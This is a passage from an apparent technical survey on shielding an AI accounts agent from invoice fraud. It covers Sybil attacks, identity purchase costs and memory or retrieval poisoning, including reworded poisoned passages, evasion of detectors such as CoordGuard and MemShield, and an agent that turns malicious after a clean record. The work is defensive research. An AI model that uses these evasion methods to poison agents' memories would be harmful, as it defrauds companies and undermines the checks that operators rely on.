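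Stannat and colleagues instead look for scoring methods in which several identities attached side by side can't together score more than the first would have scored alone. Many methods based on random visitors have this property. However, the same limit applies to the combined score of honest sources with the same introducer. If the bookkeeper introduces ten genuine clients, the agent has to treat them as cautiously as ten Sybil identities.

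Maximum flow has another weakness if the agent compares sources instead of applying a fixed threshold. An attacker can overtake another source by removing its own outgoing links. Stannat and colleagues describe maximum flow as Sybil-proof in rank too, but that holds only if those links stay in place. Suppose the company gives firm X a capacity of 5 and firm Y a capacity of 2, and X gives Y a further 4. X scores 5 and Y scores 6. If X withdraws its link, Y falls to 2 and X takes the lead, though its own score is still 5.

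### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

Maximum flow limits the fraudster to what honest sources give him. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) tried to use the same idea to let members of a large network decide which identities to accept without anyone needing to see the whole graph. Their graph is a social network. A fraudster can connect his own identities however he likes, but he can link to an honest person only if that person agrees. Links between honest and Sybil identities are called *attack edges*. The introduction to Yu's tutorial in *Distributed Computing Column 43* explains the hope that the fraudster, though able to create many identities, will struggle to get many honest users to befriend them all.

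SybilGuard uses *random routes*. Each member randomly pairs its incoming links with its outgoing links once, and a route that arrives by one link always leaves by that link's partner, whereas a random walk follows a newly chosen random link at every step. Because the pairings are fixed, two routes that travel along the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. An honest member accepts a newcomer if the newcomer's route crosses its own.

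Honest members' routes are likely to cross if the network is *fast mixing*, meaning that a random walk of roughly $\log n$ steps can end almost anywhere among the $n$ members, wherever it began. Two routes of about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ steps will then usually meet, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small crowd often share a birthday.

A Sybil identity's route has to cross an attack edge before it can meet an honest member's route. All routes that cross the same attack edge merge, and the members along the merged route keep a register with only one place per step. With $g$ attack edges and routes of length $w$, honest members therefore accept at most about $g \times w$ Sybil identities, however many exist.

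In a network of a million members, $w$ is in the thousands, so the limit is loose. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaces the one long route with many short ones. Each member sends out a number of routes proportional to the square root of the number of links in the network. Each route is about $\log n$ steps long, and members compare only the last link of each. Two random samples of 1,000 links out of a million have at least one in common about 63% of the time, and two samples of 3,000 almost always do. Short routes rarely cross an attack edge, and a further rule limits how many newcomers any one final link can admit.

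The number of Sybil identities accepted per attack edge falls from the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ to the order of $\log n$. In experiments with a million members, Yu and colleagues measured a reduction of about 200 times, to between 10 and 30 identities per attack edge.

Two false identities are enough to open a corroboration gate at $k = 2$, even though thirty false votes would hardly matter in a poll of a million people. If an attacker deceived one honest source into trusting him, creating one attack edge, SybilLimit could admit enough of his false identities to satisfy the gate several times over. Later vote-counting systems based on maximum flow reduced the number of false votes accepted to about one per attack edge. With that limit, he would have to deceive a second honest source to open the gate.

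### What happened on real social networks

Both designs assume that honest people's networks are fast mixing and that attack edges are scarce. Nobody had confirmed the first assumption when SybilGuard appeared. SybilLimit then tested three large social networks and found that they mixed quickly, but other researchers later measured much slower mixing in several networks, especially those whose links reflected close acquaintance.

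Viswanath and colleagues (2010) compared the leading designs and concluded that they all work by finding the tightly knit group around a trusted member. This causes errors when honest people also form separate groups. A foreign supplier that deals mainly with its own country's banks and accountants may have as few links to the company's circle as a group of Sybil identities. An attacker can also target people close to the trusted member, where a few links help him more than many links elsewhere.

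The second assumption held up less well when Yang and colleagues (2011) studied Renren, then a large Chinese social network. They built detectors that caught more than 100,000 Sybil accounts, and examined another 560,000 that the company had caught. Few of these accounts had links to other Sybil accounts, and most of those links were accidental, so the accounts did not form tight clusters. They had sent friend requests to ordinary users, and enough accepted to create many attack edges. An attacker with that many attack edges doesn't need his identities to vouch for one another, so a defence that searches for a tight cluster with few links to ordinary users fails to detect them.

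Later designs had more modest goals. SybilRank (2012) spreads trust from known honest accounts in several different groups, stops after a few steps and ranks accounts by how much trust they received. Human reviewers then start at the bottom of the list. On the Spanish network Tuenti, about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user complaints. Alvisi and colleagues (2013) proposed giving each honest member a list of trustworthy accounts in its own neighbourhood instead of trying to classify the whole network.

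SybilRank's result is good evidence that links can help people find fake accounts in bulk. It is weaker evidence that any single account at the top of the list is genuine, because a fraudster who has earned a few good links would also rank there. Attackers can also wait and rearrange their links as the honest network changes. In tests on real and simulated networks, this strategy made large gains against SybilLimit and eventually let attackers escape detection by SybilRank.

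### What would count as a link between an agent's sources

If Renren users accepted friend requests too easily, an agent's sources need links that are harder to get. A link is useful to the accounts agent only if an honest party created it and would have been reluctant to create one for a stranger.

Web links mostly fail this test. The fraudster can place them himself, on sites he owns or on pages where anyone can post. A link from the supplier's official website would be harder to get, but linking to a page doesn't confirm the bank account it mentions. Citations have the same weakness, because fifty invented documents can cite one another. A citation from a known source shows at most that the source's author came across the document.

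A rating from another agent costs as much as the job it describes. A fraudster can run both agents, which makes the rating nearly free, or do cheap jobs well for honest agents, as EigenTrust's spies did. ERC-8004, a draft standard from 2025 for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets clients publish feedback about agents in a common format. According to its text, Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and users are left to decide whose feedback to count. The marketplace design in *Anduin* selects feedback through the buyer's own connections, so each buyer measures reputation from a different starting point. Cheng and Friedman's theorem supports this approach, although it doesn't make the connections harder to acquire.

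Years of settled invoices are probably the most expensive link an accounts agent can observe, because the supplier had to deliver real goods to earn it. But when a supplier changes banks, that payment history is tied to the old account. The history can show that the supplier is trustworthy, but the agent still has to establish that the message announcing the change came from the supplier. If the fraudster has taken over the supplier's mailbox, he inherits all of the supplier's links. In the flow example, his claim would then score 8 and pass a gate that requires 5.

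The company has to choose which sources to trust first, such as its bank, its auditor or a supplier register, because Cheng and Friedman's result rules out a scoring rule that finds trustworthy sources from the pattern of links alone. Louck's TMA-NM requires the same choice when the operator lists trusted principals. A trust graph extends that list to sources the operator hasn't checked, such as a bookkeeping firm that a known supplier introduces, but each added link is another chance for someone to be deceived.

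For a payment, I doubt that extending trust through a graph is worth the risk. The agent can usually ask the bank or the supplier directly, and it gains little by relying on someone they trust instead. A graph seems more useful for deciding which unfamiliar messages a clerk should read, where a mistake wastes a few minutes.

Even an accurate trust graph counts parties rather than the original sources of their evidence, so the joint flow to four trusted colleagues could be large even if all four forwarded the same forged email.

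Reputation systems work better when losses are small and frequent. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the worst-case average loss per interaction shrinks as users interact more. This guarantee could benefit a company that buys thousands of cheap services from other agents, but it would be less reassuring to a company about to make one large transfer.

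### SuperLocalMemory's trust scores

Bhardwaj's SuperLocalMemory, the memory store that blocks agents whose trust falls below 0.3, has no trust graph. It scores each agent on that agent's own behaviour, so praise from other agents can't raise the score. This avoids EigenTrust's problem with mutual praise, but SuperLocalMemory also gives newcomers a higher starting score. A new agent starts at 1, the maximum, in the design and at 0.67 in the simulations, whereas a new peer in EigenTrust starts at zero.

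The design changes an agent's trust after each signal by

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of signals the system has already recorded for that agent. The size of the signal, $\delta$, is $+0.01$ for a consistent write and $-0.02$ for a contradictory one. Dividing by a number that grows with $n$ keeps a long record stable, so that an honest agent doesn't lose its standing over a few errors.

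The same stability protects an agent that turns malicious. Suppose that contradictions are the only fault the system detects and that trust can't rise above 1. If a new agent writes only contradictions, its trust falls below 0.3 after about 42 of them. An agent that has already earned 100 good signals can write about 84, so its good record doubles the number of false entries it can write before the system blocks it.

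Bhardwaj's simulation of an agent that turned malicious halfway through used a different formula but supports the same conclusion. If every bad write counted equally, the agent would have crossed the cut-off after about 77 of its 100 bad writes. Bhardwaj presents this as successful detection of a "sleeper" agent, which is fair if the aim is to stop a long poisoning campaign, but the supplier fraud takes only one write.

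That write barely affects the accounts agent's score. The new account number contradicts the old one, which lowers the score by up to 0.02, and two routine entries offset the loss. A genuine change of bank would reduce the score by the same amount. The penalty also falls on the accounts agent for storing the number, not on the fraudster who sent it.

SuperLocalMemory records which agent created each memory, who modified it and the creator's trust score at the time. These scores don't yet affect retrieval, so a memory from an agent just above the trust cut-off ranks no lower than one from an agent with a very high score. The authorship records would help an investigator find everything a compromised agent had written.

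## Wording, timing and derivation records as signs of independence

The accounts agent's own store may contain some evidence of whether four trusted colleagues are all repeating one email, which a trust graph can't show. The store holds the text of each message and usually its arrival time, and some systems also record which notes came from which originals. A program can check all of this without consulting an outside authority. However, the fraudster chooses much of this evidence, and honest sources can also look like copies.

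### Similar wording

Repeated text is the most obvious sign of copying. A simple filter compares two messages by counting the distinct words that appear in both and dividing by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The result, called the Jaccard similarity, is 1 if the messages use the same words and 0 if they share none. If the fraudster pastes one notice into five emails, this filter will treat the emails as a single source.

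He can get around it by having a language model reword the notice. Lee and Kim (2026) call this polymorphic Sybil poisoning in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. They tested it on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model. For each of 500 questions, they had a small open model write six passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words, and compared these with six nearly identical copies.

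| Filter and cut-off | Copied groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | – |
| Similar meaning, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Similar meaning, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Similar meaning, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The filters for meaning compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. This works fairly well at a cut-off of 0.95. But the false alarms in the last column are counted per pair of legitimate passages on the same topic, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of messages. Ten honest messages about one supplier form 45 pairs, so at a rate of 1.8% the agent could expect nearly one false alarm.

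Rewording also made the passages more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave the model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question: six from the attacker, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the attacker's passages were identical copies, and to 22.8% when they were reworded. The identical copies still often kept the model from answering correctly. It declined to answer 38% of questions and gave an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's to 41%. The model may have treated the reworded passages as separate pieces of evidence. The comparison used one model, one mix of passages and the most extreme form of copying, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

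A filter for wording can also make the opposite mistake of merging independent sources. Bara tested both errors together. For each of 200 fictional companies, a language model wrote four reports on revenue, based either on one memo or on four separate memos. Bara then kept the figures in each report but replaced the explanation with prepared text, so that the four explanations read either alike or differently. A program grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations and counted each group as one source.

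Making the explanations read differently raised the program's count by 1.425 sources on average. Using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.040, which could be due to chance. The program wrongly merged 62% of the pairs when four separate memos produced similar explanations, and wrongly separated 85% when one memo produced explanations that read differently. Bara tried every cut-off that could change the grouping, and none brought both error rates below 84.6%.

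The tiny effect of the memos is less surprising given that the prepared explanations contained nothing from them. So the experiment shows that whoever controls the wording can control the count, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reports would mislead such a program. Honest confirmations of a bank account are still likely to be hard cases, because a bank and a supplier register may both use a standard form, and two correct forms for the same account will be almost identical.

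The agent's memory may not preserve the original wording. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave hedged remarks to two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. Both turned every remark into a statement of fact, while a store that kept the text verbatim preserved the hedge. In one example, "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" became a statement that Alice had administrator access. Words such as "mentioned" or "I hear from accounts" show that someone is passing on a claim, so a summary that drops them removes evidence of copying before any filter can use it.

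Kwon's agents mostly responded to how confident a memory sounded and paid little attention to its stated source. When Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory to check against, they made no wrong decisions. This suggests that a second source may help, but the directory was always right, so the test doesn't cover cases where a fraudster has altered the directory too.

### Too much agreement

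The fraudster can change his words more easily than his message, because all his emails have to give the same account number. Some detectors therefore treat close agreement as a warning. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, describe one called CoordGuard, which looks for retrieved passages that are close both to the question and to one another. It scores each pair by

$$W_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\min(s_i, s_j)$$

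where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between passages $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ is the similarity between passage $i$ and the question. Taking the smaller of the two values means that both passages must be relevant. CoordGuard then links the pairs that stand out from the rest and removes the linked group with the highest score. It doesn't assess whether the passages are true.

In the main test, an attacker added three passages per question and the system retrieved five in all. When at least one of the attacker's passages got through, the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time without a defence and 16.7% with CoordGuard. But accuracy on unattacked questions fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. CoordGuard removed passages for 92% of the attacked questions and 90% of the others, so in this mode it barely distinguished between them. Most of the lost accuracy came from questions whose answer had only one source, because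 CoordGuard removed that source's passages as a suspicious group. A supplier's change of bank often has only one source too.

A more selective mode acts only when a group's score is unusually high compared with scores from harmless searches. At one setting, accuracy stayed at 31.5% and 33.1% of attacks succeeded.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the detector. When the attacker generated several candidate passages and chose those with lower scores, attack success against the mode that always removes a group rose only from 18.0% to 21.9%. Attacks using passages written to resemble one another less succeeded 29.0% of the time. The selective mode was easier to evade. When the team set it to disturb only about 5% of harmless searches, choosing lower-scoring passages cut the share of attacks it responded to from 33% to 13%, and about half the attacks succeeded. The team did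 not test an attacker who optimises against the complete defended system, and such an attacker might do better still.

CoordGuard was weakest against a single poisoned passage, which can't form a group. Attacks with one passage succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 8% for attacks with three. This suggests combining the detector with a corroboration gate, since a lone message would fail the gate and several would trigger the detector.

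Genuine corroboration would also trigger CoordGuard. When Li and colleagues gave each poisoned passage a different supporting argument, suspicious groups still formed for about 94% of questions. The same happened when each passage gave a different wrong answer. CoordGuard was grouping passages on the same subject, whether or not they agreed. If the supplier register and the bank both gave the new account number, their records would probably form a group too, and the agent would lose the evidence that the gate requires. A fraudster could exploit this by sending a message so similar to a genuine notice that the detector removes both.

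### Timing and shared writers

The way messages arrive may reveal a coordinated attack when their text doesn't. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks whether a batch of retrieved memories has overlapping writers or contains entries made in a sudden burst or in the same context. A language model judges only the borderline batches. Across 12 attacks and 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, the median share of poisoned batches detected rose from 30% to 100%. The check on writers and timing was mostly responsible for this result. With two of the models, judging entries one by one detected few or none of the poisoned ones, while this check detected at least 93%.

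MemShield also has a statistical limit of about 8.2% on false alarms. This kind of limit holds on average, provided that new harmless batches resemble those used to calibrate the system. A supplier that really changes banks may produce an unusual batch, because it will probably email its customers, update its website and inform its sales staff in the same week, which looks much like a coordinated burst.

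The fraudster can send his messages a week apart from different accounts. The abstract of *MemShield* reports no result against an attacker who does this. Waiting has little downside for him except that the real supplier may write in the meantime. The check on writers also can't identify independent sources if the memory system lists the accounts agent as the writer of every note, so the system has to store the original sender too.

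### Derivation records and disjoint roots

Text and timing are indirect evidence of copying. A derivation record is more direct, because the system logs each copy or summary as it makes it. The rule in *Stored Is Not Supported*, under which independent items share no root, treats such a record as a graph, with an arrow from each item to anything the system derived from it. If $R_u$ is the set of acceptable roots that lead to item $u$, then $u$ and $v$ are independent if

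$$R_u \neq \varnothing,\quad R_v \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

The first two conditions matter because two notes of unknown origin would otherwise pass, since empty sets have nothing in common.

Suppose the accounts agent has stored five items about the supplier's new account number.

| Item | Derived from | Roots |
|---|---|---|
| A. March note | The email | Email |
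| B. Weekly summary | A | Email |
| C. Note on a letter | A letter in a shared folder | Letter |
| D. Record of the clerk's phone call | The call | Call |
| E. Supplier profile | A and D | Email, call |

A and B share the email, so they count as one source even if their wording differs. A and D are independent, and together they would open a gate at $k = 2$. E is not independent of A or D, although it contains everything they contribute. If the system had replaced A and D with the profile, a gate that compared notes would find only one item and reject a properly checked account number. The system can avoid this error by keeping and comparing the original records.

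A and C also pass, because the email and the letter are different roots. If the fraudster wrote both, the gate opens for him.

*Stored Is Not Supported* tests its rules on 24 hand-written cases, 19 of which involve a statement that the agent should not make without qualification. A rule that checked only the sources' labels let 18 of the 19 through. The full system blocked 17, qualified the other two and allowed all five legitimate statements. The blocked cases included three in which several records descended from the same root. But the authors entered the roots for each case by hand, and their program doesn't yet trace them through a full graph. The test therefore confirms that the rule works when the record is right, but doesn't show whether an agent can produce such a record.

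### Links that the record misses

A derivation record is difficult to produce because an agent typically reads several memories before it writes a new one, and nobody can be sure which of them influenced it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that links each new memory to the ones the agent had retrieved and estimates the strength of each link with a weight from 0 to 1. The system can give all links the same weight, use a second language model to judge them, or measure the attention of the agent's own model to each memory. Every writer also signs its entries with a cryptographic key, and a log makes later changes detectable.

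MemLineage then looks for paths from outside content to a memory. If every link on such a path reaches a cut-off $\tau$, the memory counts as untrusted. The agent can still use it to answer questions, but the system refuses any payment or other sensitive action that relies on it. The system doesn't set a number of sources that would make the memory trusted, so the fraudster gains nothing by sending more messages.

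Ouyang and Hou found that MemLineage stopped all three types of attack they tested, while a system that only checked signatures stopped one. The signature check failed when the agent had rewritten the attacker's content in its own summary, because the agent had written and signed that summary itself. In a separate test on six banking tasks, with an agent deliberately made vulnerable, every attack succeeded against signatures alone and none succeeded against MemLineage. The main comparison used scripted attacks without a live language model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but gives little idea of how well MemLineage would estimate links in practice.

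Those estimates become less reliable as a claim passes through more summaries. Ouyang and Hou modelled a case in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it, which gives weights of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. A cut-off of 0.30 keeps the first four links but misses the fifth, so the fifth summary loses its untrusted label. They conclude that a system that allows five steps needs a cut-off of 0.10 or lower. But with a cut-off that low, an honest note could be labelled untrusted just because the agent had retrieved a loosely related email while writing it.

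Ouyang and Hou assume an attacker who knows how MemLineage works but doesn't probe the running system to find its cut-off. They leave probing to later work. To evade the record, the attacker would need the agent to restate his claim in a way that makes its link to the original look weak. This is harder than rewording an email, because the operator's system assigns the link's weight and the attacker may not see the result.

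### Separate roots from one author

None of this helps if the fraudster forged both the email and the letter outside the system, where no log connects them. The threats considered in *Stored Is Not Supported* include this attack, in which someone spreads false records across several web domains. The paper's rule would catch the attack if the records were linked to their common source, but the attacker has no reason to supply that link.

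Signatures don't reveal a single fraudster behind several names either, because the fraudster can hold a separate key for each name. *Stored Is Not Supported* warns that authenticating a source doesn't establish that it is honest or independent.

The agent could ask each source to declare where it got the account number, but sources can hide what they copied. Bara notes that a group working together could also invent separate origins. He suggests that cryptography might let two sources prove that their declared origins don't overlap without revealing them. This could help a journalist who has to protect informants, but it wouldn't protect the accounts agent from a false declaration, because the proof would cover only what the sources chose to declare.

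### Repetition without an attacker

Derivation records are more useful against repetition that the system itself produces. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) studied agents that save lessons from their own work for other agents to use. Several agents may report the same lesson because they read the same outdated note or received the same instructions. Their system, GovMem, groups reports that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event and looks for evidence against the lesson. It then saves the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person.

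Qi and colleagues measured *false promotion*, the share of saved memories that the system should not have saved. They first used artificial examples, then 120 real, human-labelled candidates from their own projects.

| Test and rule | False promotion | Valid memories saved automatically | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: count reports | 0.597 | 100% | 0% |
| Artificial: count unique sources | 0.625 | 50% | 0% |
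| Artificial: GovMem | 0.040 | 96% | 15% |
| Real: count reports | 0.442 | 100% | 0% |
| Real: count unique sources | 0.400 | 99% | 0% |
| Real: GovMem's dependency checks | 0.032 | 45% | 69% |
| Real: review everything correlated | 0.033 | 88% | 49% |

In the artificial test, counting unique sources did slightly worse than counting every report. Counting unique sources rejected half the valid memories and still accepted many false ones. GovMem did much better, though the team had built these examples around the signals GovMem checks. On the real candidates, GovMem was about as safe as in the artificial test but sent more than two-thirds of them to a person. A simple rule that sent all correlated evidence to a person was just as safe and automatically saved nearly twice as many valid memories. Working out exactly how reports depended on one another brought little benefit over noticing that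 they might be dependent.

The results were worse on records from outside coding agents. Qi and colleagues selected 133 candidates that looked promising, suspicious or borderline. Human reviewers found none safe to save automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. An earlier check had judged 11 of them verified, but mostly on the basis of routine test output, warnings or the agent's account of its own work. An accounts agent could make a similar mistake by treating a message such as "supplier record processed successfully" as confirmation of the account number.

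These 133 candidates were chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show that automatic saving always fails. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether to reject a candidate or review it further. There was no candidate that both considered safe.

Repetition can build up within a single agent as well. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured how much of a search result comes from one original claim and its descendants. They gave higher-ranked records more weight:

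$$\text{ED} = \frac{\sum_r w_r b_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}, \qquad w_r = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $r$ is a record's place in the results, $b_r$ is 1 if the record descends from the claim and 0 otherwise, and $s_r$ is its similarity to the claim. A single exact copy at the top of four results gives a value of 0.39.

The team placed an old claim in four memory systems and had each system retrieve it six times. When the systems only read the claim, its share of the results stayed at about 39%. When they wrote a new note after each search, its share rose to 93%. Even after a verified correction, the old claim made up about two-thirds of the results over the next 30 searches, and the model gave the outdated answer to 20%–23% of questions. It never gave the outdated answer when the systems had only read the claim.

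The experiment forced a new note after every search, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But the same process could affect the accounts agent if it saves a note each time someone asks for the supplier's bank details. If it answered six requests with a false account number, it would add six more notes supporting that number. If the notes repeated the old number instead, they could crowd out a genuine change.

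The proposed remedy keeps one record from each family of related notes, removes claims that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to prefer verified facts. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0%. Keeping one record per family without the other steps lowered accuracy to 65.1%, apparently because it also removed useful context. The method also depended on family labels supplied by the benchmark and on a reliable correction. When the correction was missing or unreliable, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 21.2%. Accepting a false correction would be especially harmful for the accounts agent, because it would remove the genuine account number from consideration.

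### What a clean check is worth

A warning and the absence of a warning are not equally informative. Suppose a filter catches a share $d$ of messages that have a common author and wrongly flags a share $f$ of independent ones. A warning multiplies the odds of a common author by $d/f$, and a clean result multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

As a rough illustration, Lee and Kim's filter with a cut-off of 0.95 gives $d = 0.858$ and $f = 0.018$, if we ignore that one figure is based on groups and the other on pairs. With these values, a warning multiplies the odds of a common author by about 48, and a clean result divides them by about seven.

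That sevenfold reduction assumes the fraudster doesn't check his messages first. If he can run a similar filter on his own computer, he can keep rewording them until they pass. Then $d$ is close to zero, and a clean result gives the agent almost no evidence that the messages are independent. He can plan the timing of his messages in the same way. He has less control over the company's derivation record, but he doesn't need to change it if his messages enter as separate roots.

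Similar wording is much weaker evidence against independence than a reliable derivation record that traces two notes to the same original. The agent can still treat two sources as one on weaker signs, because wrongly merging honest sources usually means only an extra phone call, whereas counting two fraudulent sources as independent can lose the whole payment.

But it shouldn't count the remaining sources as independent just because no check has connected them. With a language model and some cheap accounts, the fraudster could write his five messages in different words, send them over several weeks, and give them valid signatures from five domains and five separate roots.

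## What it costs to buy identities, history and proof of personhood

The fraudster's disguises cost him time and money. A defence doesn't have to make them impossible if it can make them cost more than he expects to gain. Suppose he spends $F$ on fixed costs, such as writing the messages and opening a bank account to receive the money, and $C(k)$ on $k$ identities that the agent will accept as sources. The attack succeeds with probability $s$ and then earns him $G$. On average, it pays when

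$$F + C(k) < sG$$

*A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) describes a similar economic model, in which an attack succeeds only if the value of the attacker's objective divided by the cost of one identity exceeds a critical value. In the formula above, that critical value is $k/s$ if fixed costs are negligible and every identity costs the same. With two identities and a 1% chance of success, the objective must be worth more than 200 times the cost of an identity.

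### A small purchase and a large transfer

These two examples use invented figures. In one, an agent buys a $40 item from an unfamiliar seller if two sources recommend the seller. In the other, the accounts agent sends $50,000 to a supplier's new account if two sources confirm the account number. The fraudster has fixed costs of $50 and succeeds 1% of the time. The last column gives the most he could pay for each of his two identities and still break even.

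| Target | Companies attacked | Expected gain | Break-even price per identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 purchase | 1 | $0.40 | none |
| $40 purchase | 1,000 | $400 | $175 |
| $50,000 transfer | 1 | $500 | $225 |
| $50,000 transfer | 100 | $50,000 | $24,975 |

For an attacker targeting only one company, the small purchase isn't worth attacking even if identities are free. The transfer is worth attacking if identities cost less than $225 each, or less than $90 each if the company raises its threshold to five.

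The rows with many companies assume that the fraudster reuses the same two identities, so their cost per attempt falls as he adds targets. If he had to pay again for each company, the cost per attempt wouldn't fall. He would then lose money, however many companies he attacked, if each attempt cost more than 40 cents for the $40 purchase or more than $500 for the transfer. A sign of independence therefore deters fraud much better if the fraudster has to pay for it again with every claim.

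Reusing the false account number carries some risk for him, because his later attempts will fail if one company reports it and the others hear about it.

### What identities sell for

Many online platforms verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

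Accounts with a history are sold in a separate market. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) collected sellers' advertised prices. Xiong, Li and colleagues (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026) measured the cost of manipulating an AI agent's rating under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, on three blockchains up to May 2026. *SoK* (2023), which compares ways of verifying users, lists prices for forged documents.

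| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message verification, average across platforms | Russia $0.08, UK $0.10, US $0.26, Australia $3.24, Japan $4.93 | University of Cambridge |
| The same for one messaging app, average across countries | Telegram $0.89, WhatsApp $1.02 | University of Cambridge |
| Established account, median asking price | Facebook $14, X $17, Instagram $298, TikTok $755, YouTube $759 | *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* |
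| A manipulated agent rating, median | Base $0.0027, BNB Smart Chain $0.0042, Ethereum $0.055 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Fake identity document | $200 | *SoK* |

New accounts cost far less than the break-even price of $225, even in Japan. An agent that accepts any email address as a source doesn't even require a phone number, and a new domain name costs a few dollars a year.

An accepted identity can cost more than its listed price because some verification attempts fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, each verified account from the first provider would cost about five times the listed price. At the average US price, that would still be only about $1.24.

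The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements. But a fraudster can usually buy a phone number from a cheaper country, unless the agent requires one from the supplier's own country.

### Several identities on one phone number

The fraudster may also pay less per identity than these prices suggest. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, studied what happens when one phone number, device or network address supports several identities. If the shared resource costs $K$ and supports $m$ identities, and each identity also has its own cost $c$, then $g$ identities cost

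$$K\left\lceil \frac{g}{m} \right\rceil + gc$$

instead of $g(K+c)$. Maleki and colleagues applied this to Google accounts, using prices from 2013–2014 because they found no newer set that covered every cost. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, a single-use verification code cost $0.14, and an email account with a solved captcha cost about half a cent. If each SIM card supported five accounts, 60 accounts cost between $2.02 and $5.38. With a separate code for every account, they cost $8.74. A defender who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With COTSI's newer code prices for the US and the UK, the factor ranges from about 1.2 to 4.3.

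At $k = 2$, sharing a number within one service saves the fraudster only cents. Sharing it between services, which the model doesn't cover, could matter more. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that "one SIM card can be used for hundreds of different platforms". If an agent counts an email account, a marketplace account and a messaging account as three sources, all three may have been registered with the same SIM card.

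Higher prices can also burden honest users without affecting attackers. In the phone example, raising the price of single codes does this because honest users buy codes while attackers buy SIM cards. Maleki and colleagues found that limiting each number to three accounts removed the attacker's saving from buying SIM cards at $0.42 each, without making a first account more expensive. The accounts agent could similarly count all identities with the same phone number as one source. The fraudster would then have to buy a second SIM card to count as a second source.

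### Fees, stakes and computing power

A company could instead charge each source a fee, but an amount that deters a fraudster may also exclude honest sources, as with Friedman and Resnick's entry fees. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) adds that a price most people can afford is just a "cost of doing business" for a wealthy attacker.

The 2012 review reports that recurring fees deter Sybil attacks better than a single test, because an attacker can recover a one-time cost through the attack. Recurring fees work well against someone who needs to keep many identities for years, but the supplier fraud takes about a month, so a monthly fee would add only one or two payments per identity. An honest bookkeeper who confirms a change of bank once in ten years would have to pay the fee for all ten years, or start paying only when the change happens and look like a newcomer.

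Honest sources fare better with a stake, like the deposit that Gatta and colleagues studied, because they lose the money only if their report proves false. To deter the attack on a single $50,000 transfer, each of the two sources would have to post at least $225 if the fraudster always lost the deposits, or $450 if he lost them half the time. At 10% annual interest, tying up $450 for a week would cost an honest source less than a dollar.

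This calculation assumes a separate deposit for each claim. If the fraudster could show the same deposit to 100 companies, the deposit would have to be about $25,000 per identity to deter him. Someone also has to hold the money and decide which reports were false, so the company still needs a trusted party. A bank that confirms account details as a routine service has little reason to risk a deposit on each answer.

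Penalties also depend on detection. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design in which AI models rank one another's answers, multiplies the expected penalty by the share of rounds in which the network detects collusion. In its simulations, running more than one identity was never profitable as long as the network penalised mutual support heavily and joining cost far more than operating. A network may be able to detect mutual support when the same models take part in many rounds, but it has much less evidence when two identities confirm one account number and then disappear.

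Unlike a phone number, proof of work, such as the puzzle in Douceur's resource tests, can't be reused for a second identity. But a puzzle that cost the fraudster $225 in computing would cost an honest supplier at least as much, and the fraudster may not pay for his computers. Maleki and colleagues cite a study by Laurie and Clayton, who concluded that proof of work wouldn't stop spam. Spammers could use large numbers of hijacked machines, so any puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden legitimate senders. Later designs by Gupta and colleagues improve on this by letting honest identities do far less work than the attacker during a heavy attack, but a fraudster who needs only two identities doesn't have to mount one.

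### Age and track record

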